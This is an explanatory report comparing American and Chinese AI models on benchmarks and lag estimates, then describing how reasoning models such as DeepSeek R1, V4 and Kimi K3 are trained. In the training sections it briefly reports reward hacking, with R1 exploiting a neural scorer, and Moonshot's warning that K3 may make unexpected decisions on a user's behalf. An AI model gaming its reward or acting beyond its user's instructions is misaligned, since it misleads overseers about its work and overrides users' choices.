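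PortBench produces a much larger gap, 44 per cent against 78. Its questions are secret, which suggests that V4 did well on the public software test partly because it had trained on similar material. Distillation could also make a model stronger on familiar tasks than on new ones. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4, with 73 per cent on the public software test and 41 on PortBench, which makes both explanations less certain. Unless OpenAI's model had the same problem, PortBench may just be a harder test on which weaker models from any country do badly. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

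Kimi K3 is a different kind of counter-example. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a fully private benchmark, AA-Briefcase, in which models work through business projects with thousands of files and produce finished documents. *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rating of 1543 for K3, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model. K3 can't have memorised the tasks, but its developers may have trained it heavily on office work in general. That training would help on AA-Briefcase, and much less on an unusual test such as PortBench.

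SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which covers 447 models, compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same model and test. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Its three metrics put the American lead at between 1.4 and 6.8 per cent.

### CAISI's other evaluations

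Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) tested soon after its release in November 2025, had already shown the same pattern of scores as V4. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93 per cent to 92, and was within a point of it on a broad knowledge test. On the Cybench cybersecurity challenges, it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 74. It also trailed Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, on all three tests that required it to act as an agent. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

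CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 and well below the older Opus 4.6. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, a lag of only about four months.

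CAISI's reports put V4 eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six months behind, but the test suite changed between them. CAISI gives each subject equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test listed in the V4 evaluation, so it counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 did poorly on it. The GLM-5.2 results include no abstract reasoning test, which may explain part of the two-month difference.

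*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a narrower assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. K3 scored 32 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the benchmark's most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks, whereas the leading models reached it on 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step network exercise, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. On these scores, K3 clearly outperformed other open-weight models and clearly trailed the American leaders, but its place on the agencies' overall cybersecurity scale is based on ExploitBench alone.

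### Objections to the method

CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope. Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones, while others depend partly on luck or on how the evaluator words the instructions. The formula has only one parameter per task, so it can't represent this difference. For this reason, the ECI has a slope for each benchmark. CAISI says it chose its version because it is simple and predicts results well. Given V4's scores on the agentic tests, adding slopes would probably change its rating but not raise it to GPT-5.5's.

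Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to any single trend line drawn through several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that it is a mistake to measure all models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period it comes from. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use a separate set of tests for each. In their account, one closed lab jumps ahead at the start of an era, and others then work out how it did so. Open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. CAISI's trend lines start with o1 and continue unbroken through the change from reasoning to agents, so they would miss such a cycle.

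This result is compatible with a steady lag, however. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the *first* closed model of an era, and by then the closed labs have released several better ones. The researchers also chose their tests based on "personal taste and popularity", whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) defends fitted lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether a gap is growing or shrinking. The blogger concedes that fitted lines hide sudden changes of trend, but counts only one or two such changes in about five years. None came from making models bigger, scaling01 argues, so K3's size alone was no reason to expect another.

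Outsiders can't check PortBench, since publishing the questions would ruin it. This matters more than usual because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips. There is some evidence that CAISI treated the Chinese models fairly. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and used Z.ai's own prompt in GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, which raised the scores. It also published findings that favour the Chinese models, such as that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. PortBench doesn't uniformly favour American models either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent, 17 points below the older GPT-5.5.

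The test conditions may also have favoured the American models. CAISI gave each model the same general-purpose agent software and a fixed token limit per task. According to scaling01, Chinese models tend to use more tokens for the same work, so a token limit may cut them off earlier. A dollar limit would favour models with cheaper tokens. Either limit is reasonable, but a buyer would care more about the cost in dollars.

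When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it also switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it means GLM-5.2 was compared with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers could not use.

### Votes and weighted averages

The Arena ratings, by contrast, are based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. A formula like CAISI's converts the votes into ratings, with an opposing model taking the place of the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first in March 2026, with 1,503 points. xAI, Google and OpenAI had between 1,481 and 1,495, while Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424.

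The commonly cited figure for the American lead that month is 2.7 per cent. The company ratings above give 3.6 per cent between Anthropic and Alibaba, so the lower figure presumably compares a different pair of models. Neither percentage means much, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing a single vote. The useful figure is the 54-point difference, which implies that voters would choose Anthropic's model over Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. This lead is small, but voters judge how good an answer looks to them, often on questions that both models can handle, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks that take hours.

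Most news reports quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. The current version uses nine tests, with office work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter of the score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One private test, AA-Briefcase, counts for 15 per cent.

scaling01 objected in July that the firm picks the weights by hand and ignores how difficult or informative each test is. At that time agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the index. scaling01 considered it a good measure of everyday usefulness and a poor one of general capability. The difference affects forecasts as well. Extending the trends on this index, scaling01 had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On the ECI the lines never crossed.

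Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as they become too easy, and each revision shifts the gap even if no model has changed. At the end of April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. After a revision in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put them at 55 and 43, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and K3 also doubled, from 3 points to 6. In July, when Fable 5 stood at 60, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that K3 had scored 57. By September, Fable 5 was at 50 and K3 at 44, according to the announcement that The Code reposted.

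Both revisions lowered the Chinese models' scores more than the US models'. Chinese developers may have tuned their models for the old tests, but the wider gap alone doesn't prove this, because harder tests also spread models further apart for mathematical reasons, as CAISI's formula shows.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro from October to December

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell after its launch because of a revised index and new American models. On 23 October 2026 it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

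Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index. Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly, because a difference may reflect the new tests as well as the models (Raschka, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's score, for instance, went from 53 to 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI had since replaced that model with a newer one.

Artificial Analysis's rankings by profession use their own mix of tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how the revision affected K3.1 Pro's overall score. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked between sixth and eighth in finance, strategy, law, medicine, engineering and economics. GPT-6 Astra ranked above it in all six fields and Fable 5.1 in five, although K3.1 Pro had been two points ahead of both on the overall index less than two weeks earlier. These rankings suggest that K3.1 Pro's near-lead in October depended a good deal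 on which tests the index contained.

Meanwhile, American companies kept releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new index on 28 October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and then came GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second. At about the same time, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than Carbon.

The Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale, makes it possible to isolate the effect of these releases. As Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains, it uses item response theory to compare models across different sets of tests. A change in the main index's weights should therefore affect it much less. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, used the Progress Index to measure the gap in days. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro had 337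 points, about the level of Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.2 had 368. Fable 5.2 did not yet exist when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so new American models were enough to put K3.1 Pro well behind, even without the main index's revision.

The 31-point difference is large. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, so K3.1 Pro was more than twice as far from the frontier as from Ergo. The gap looks smaller when measured in days, because Fable 5.1 was only three months old.

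### From scores to months

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first equalled or beat a model's score to when the developer published that model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, counting from Fable 5.1's release at the beginning of September to 4 November. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 95 days and Ergo 175.

The size of the gap depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service twelve days before it published the weights, and counting from then gives 52 days. That figure is the better measure of what Moonshot could build, but the longer one, based on the release of the weights, is more relevant to people who want to run the model themselves.

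Lag at release also differs from lag today. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, simply because 29 days had passed.

For Kimi K3, the method of counting mattered as much as the choice of index:

| Scale and method | Months behind in July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
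| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 | scaling01 |
| Progress Index, from publication of weights | 3.1 | Raschka |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 | scaling01 |

The ECI rows use scaling01's own estimate of 155.5 for K3, which was based on the few results then available and has a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's scores from May, the bottom of that interval corresponds roughly to GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old when K3 appeared, and the top corresponds to GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. A difference of a few points therefore changes the estimated lag by about four months, so an estimate of "five months" means between three and seven. scaling01's earlier estimate, converted from K3's Artificial Analysis score, was 158.3, which would have put K3 level with GPT-5.5.

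Moonshot's own choice of tests would have produced the smallest gap. K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and higher than Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among the 35. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro when Epoch ran its own test on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

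### The lag behind unreleased models

All these figures compare public models, so they leave out what labs have in-house. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Customers got Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about equal to it, three and a half months later. If that delay was typical, Chinese models were several months further behind American labs' in-house models than the published figures suggest.

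Mythos may not be a typical case, since Anthropic held it back because of its hacking ability. Chinese labs also keep models to themselves for a while, if only to test them, and that time should be subtracted from the total gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to the true gap.

The lag can also be measured forward, as the time a Chinese lab will need to match today's best American model. This requires a forecast, and the lag is longer when the leader has just made a jump. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models as a group would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Moonshot's steeper trend gave a date of 23 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval beginning on 7 November.

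Moonshot seems to have been faster than scaling01 forecast. When K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, it was level with Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on the Progress Index. If Fable 5 was about as good as Mythos Preview, Moonshot passed that level within six and a half months of Mythos Preview's announcement, two months ahead of scaling01's central estimate and slightly before the start of the forecast interval. But the forecast was for the ECI, on which K3 had looked weaker than on Artificial Analysis' scales, so K3.1 Pro might not have reached Mythos Preview's level there. Seventeen days after K3.1 Pro's launch, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which no Chinese model had matched by 3 December.

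## Reasoning models: how each side trains them

Nearly all the models compared so far are reasoning models. American and Chinese companies appear to train them in much the same way, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024. DeepSeek published a detailed account of its training method four months later, and Chinese companies have since described their methods more fully than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders have therefore learned much of what they know about training reasoning models from Chinese companies, although American models have produced the strongest results.

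### OpenAI's o1 and the faster frontier

Before o1, researchers could get a model to reason a little by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question. They could also fine-tune it on worked solutions written by people, but these are expensive to collect and tend to limit the model to the quality of its examples. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI released preview versions on 12 September 2024 and reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. It didn't publish the training algorithm, and it showed users only summaries of the chains.

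Progress was faster after o1. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. These rates come from fitting a straight line to the record-setting models of each kind, 13 with reasoning and ten without, using data from 1 September 2026.

Reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects other improvements in 2025 and 2026, such as larger data centres. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and came out 25 days apart. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. The 6.6-point gain came from post-training alone and is slightly more than a year's progress at the old rate.

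### Why longer thinking raises accuracy

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can't do much more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and use its partial results in later steps.

A long chain also leaves the model room to correct its mistakes, and even a modest ability to do so helps a lot on long problems. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete all 50 without a mistake in about 60 per cent of attempts (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). If it catches and corrects half its mistakes, the figure rises to about 78 per cent. The example is simplified, since real mistakes are not independent of one another.

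Another way to use more computation is to run the model many times and take the most common answer. This raised the score of one early DeepSeek model from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The method works when the wrong answers differ from one another, so that the correct answer is the most common. If the model usually makes the same mistake, the method makes a wrong answer more likely.

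More thinking can partly make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek V4 has one mode that answers directly and two that think first, for different lengths of time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, with a larger thinking budget, performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks despite having less than a fifth of its parameters. But V4-Flash does worse on the most difficult agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, where more thinking can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned.

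### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company skipped the usual fine-tuning on human solutions because it suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked the model only to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own markers.

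The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and correct use of the markers. To measure accuracy, software compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran programs against a set of tests. DeepSeek did not reward the reasoning itself, and chose not to train a second neural network to judge it, because models can learn to exploit a judge's faults and earn high rewards for bad work, a problem known as reward hacking.

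The training algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of attempts, and software calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group. If an attempt earns reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the six wrong ones slightly less likely.

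A correct attempt counts for more when correct attempts are rare. DeepSeek used groups of 16, where a single correct attempt would have an advantage of about +3.87. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, and a base model good enough to solve them occasionally by luck.

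Each update also has limits. Let ρ be the probability of some output under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The algorithm tries to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the objective stops increasing once an update has made a successful attempt more likely by a factor of 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β determines how heavily that distance is penalized. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a long run.

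The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially difficult with long reasoning, because the model may later abandon what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing complete attempts. The later *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO was therefore useful mainly because it needed less computing power and was easier to use.

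DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or more than five million attempts in total. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, while the average human participant scored 37.8. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not favour longer answers. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

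The model also checked its work more often as training progressed. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

R1-Zero built on reasoning that was already in the training data of its base model, V3-Base. That data included a great deal of mathematics and code, with worked reasoning, and some of the web pages in it contained answers from OpenAI models. DeepSeek says this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve.

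### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of a chain, and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with the same rule-based rewards, plus one for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding scores.
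3. It collected good answers from the resulting model, added material on writing and other subjects, and used about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with neural reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The order of the stages matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that the second stage's strict rules protect reasoning skills while they are still fragile, and that the less reliable neural rewards become usable once those skills are established. Even then, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

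DeepSeek compared R1 with V3 and with the December 2024 version of o1, for which it used OpenAI's published scores:

| Test | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
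| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on competition problems but trailed it on science, practical programming and factual knowledge. DeepSeek attributed the weakness in programming to too few software engineering tasks in training and expected the next version to do better. R1 also scored lower than R1-Zero on the science benchmark GPQA, 71.5 per cent against 75.8, so making the model more readable and more general may have made it somewhat worse at science.

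Memorisation could have inflated some of these scores, because V3-Base's training data run to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but admits that its filter can't catch paraphrases. A Chinese national olympiad held after the cut-off is a better test. R1 scored 78.8 per cent on it, against 43.2 for V3, so memorisation doesn't explain most of the improvement.

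DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000. It used 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, and priced each hour at $2. The total excludes training V3-Base, earlier experiments on other chips, and salaries, but it shows that the reasoning stage was cheap for a company that already had a good base model. This helps explain how other developers followed so quickly.

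Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), thought R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to that point. The article also reports that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models.

### Training specialists and merging them

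DeepSeek trained R1 as a single model on every kind of task. This becomes difficult as developers add more kinds of task, because improvement in one can undo progress in another. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or following instructions, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It also trained specialists for different amounts of thinking, by varying the maximum length and the penalty for long answers. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single final model.

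The merging method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher for that subject provides the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training reduces the difference, measured as

Σ p(student) × ln[p(student) / p(teacher)],

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Because the student is learning from its own attempts, the teacher can correct mistakes that the student actually makes. The student also gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer.

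Other developers often save computation by checking only the token that the student chose. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each and the teacher gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The feedback is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ +0.59 if the student chooses the first token and ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 if it chooses the second, so it depends heavily on chance. DeepSeek instead calculates the sum over all tokens, which is 0.51 here whichever token the student chooses, and found that this made training more stable.

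Several companies now use versions of this method. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the short-video company Kuaishou, describes five specialist models for different kinds of programming and web work, merged by on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash can combine its teachers' feedback with rewards for correct results, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Z.ai had already trained separate experts and combined them for GLM-4.5 in mid-2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, also from 2025, describes a four-stage sequence closer to R1's.

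American companies have also worked on this method. Nvidia used it for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and DeepSeek cites earlier work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup. "Distillation" here means that the teachers are the company's own models, not a competitor's.

Tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a report, are harder to reward. For R1, DeepSeek trained a separate network to score each answer, and saw the model exploit the network's scoring. V4 scores its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its scoring. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring robust and requires few human labels. A model that scores its own answers could also learn to prefer its own errors, so outside evaluations matter more for these tasks than for mathematics.

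### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had been working on reinforcement learning for agents since the first Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating practice tasks at large scale and a joint stage of reinforcement learning in which the model acted in real and simulated environments. Moonshot applied this experience to a much larger network in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro uses.

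*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's reason for making K3 so large, which was that open models had advanced quickly in post-training but had barely grown, with most still at around a trillion parameters. If everyone applied similar post-training to bases of similar size, Moonshot argued, open models would end up resembling one another while the best closed models moved further ahead. DeepSeek, by contrast, designed V4 mainly to process long contexts efficiently. Moonshot also improved this efficiency, but it put more weight on enlarging the base.

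K3's post-training closely resembles V4's. Moonshot trained specialists in three areas (general tasks, agent work and coding) at three levels of thinking effort, then distilled these nine specialists into one model. Moonshot argues in its technical report on K3 (2026) that this range of training lets the model combine skills and carry out long tasks reliably.

Training agents takes a lot of infrastructure besides the model. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model can edit files and run programs without affecting anything else. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during training and evaluation. Its system can save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, so an attempt that takes hours can be paused and resumed.

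This training had side effects. Moonshot warned when it announced K3 that the model's output can become unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass all its earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session. K3 may also make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, which Moonshot attributes to its emphasis on long, difficult tasks.

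K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it is useful evidence of what extra reinforcement learning can do. To train the model on hundreds of fields jointly, Moonshot AI improved its training software, sandboxes and quality checks on practice tasks. It says each increase in reinforcement learning now brings "stable, predictable returns". Training so many fields jointly looks like a departure from V4, where DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, though both approaches evidently work.

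The gains were very uneven. Franzen reports these results from Artificial Analysis' independent tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (programming for scientific research) | 59% | 61% |
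| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23% | 25% |

K3.1 Pro's odds of success are about 14 times K3's on Terminal-Bench, but only 1.1 times K3's on CritPt. The simplest explanation is that extra reinforcement learning helps most with tasks like those the model practised. Command-line work is easy to practise because a program can test the result. Research physics has far fewer suitable problems, and it may also depend more on what the base model learned in pre-training.

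The Terminal-Bench result probably exaggerates the improvement in coding. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose only from 56 to 61 per cent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 limits the resources available for each task and marks the results strictly, so K3 may have failed many tasks for reasons that training could fix quickly.

### What companies publish

The conventional approach to post-training came from American publications. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 explained how to fine-tune a model on examples and then apply reinforcement learning with human preferences. DeepSeek used both as points of comparison for R1. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but its GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

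The leading American companies have mostly kept to that practice. The system cards they publish with new models chiefly describe capabilities, behaviour and safety test results. A card may list reinforcement learning as part of the training, but without enough detail for a reader to reproduce the model. Anthropic's secrecy about how it built Claude Fable 5 is typical.

The Chinese reports are much more specific. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the model's size, the amount of pre-training data (33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro), the optimiser and the formula for merging specialists, and explains how the company dealt with unstable training. The R1 papers add group sizes, learning rates, reward formulas and costs. Moonshot published a 47-page report on K3 and released some of its training software. Its launch post for K3.1 Pro was less detailed, describing the increase in post-training compute without giving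 a figure.

This openness lets Chinese companies improve on one another's methods quickly. For example, K3 uses an attention design from DeepSeek-V2 and a refined version of DeepSeek-V3's way of sharing work among experts. American companies can use the same reports without revealing anything in return. If they have found better training methods, outsiders can see only the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the American lead comes from better algorithms and how much from using similar ones with more compute.

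### Competition problems and research problems

In late 2026, OpenAI's results in mathematics went beyond competitions. On 26 October it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems each with a $1 million prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

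On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron in many dimensions are connected by a fairly short path along its edges, one whose length grows no faster than some power of the number of faces. The disproof matters for linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources, because the field's classic algorithm moves from corner to corner along such edges. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who has long worked on the problem, discussed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

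No Chinese lab appears to have announced a mathematical result of this importance. The best-known Chinese successes are in competitions. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a difficult American university contest. In one of Moonshot's research demonstrations, its K3 model took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysical relations that physicists already knew. Moonshot estimates that this would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. K3 read more than 20 papers, tested over 300 models of dense matter and found inconsistencies in published formulas.

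Benchmarks show a similar pattern. Franzen gives these scores for K3.1 Pro and the American models of October 2026:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | Moonshot |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52 | 61 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| CritPt | 25 | 32 | – | Artificial Analysis |

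The first two rows are the most informative. Both tests involve working at a command line, but K3.1 Pro is level with Opus 5.5 on general tasks and 25 points behind on scientific ones. Moonshot published both results and had no reason to make its model look weak in science. But it combined scores from different testers and agent software, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Models from other open developers have the same weakness. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a separate family of open models, found that the family's largest model beat one version of GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use, but that expert scientific reasoning remained its main gap. It also put GLM-5.2 far ahead of every other open-weight model on CritPt. So Chinese labs can make progress on research-level problems, and their training doesn't inevitably leave models weak in science.

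The gap looks wider on research problems than on competition problems, but competition tests may understate it because the best models now solve nearly every problem on them. In CAISI's results for the SMT contest, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 are three points apart, which is a fourfold difference in the odds of solving a problem. The difference between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench Science is smaller, at 2.8-fold. The SMT ratio is very uncertain because the contest has so few problems, but a near-tie on an easy test can't show that two models are equally good at mathematics.

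There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. A competition problem has a short solution that the organisers already know, and thousands of similar problems exist for practice. With an open problem, nobody knows which approach will work, so a company may need to pay for many long attempts that fail. A proof checker can confirm whether a finished proof is correct, but it gives little help in finding the idea behind it. A company with more computing power can search for longer, even if its training method is no better.

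Readers can't tell from OpenAI's proofs how long that search was or how often it failed, because a company can choose which results to announce. A fairer comparison would use the same open problems and the same budget for American and Chinese models. Outside mathematicians with enough computing power could already run the Chinese half of that comparison on open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

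## Models that see, hear and generate video

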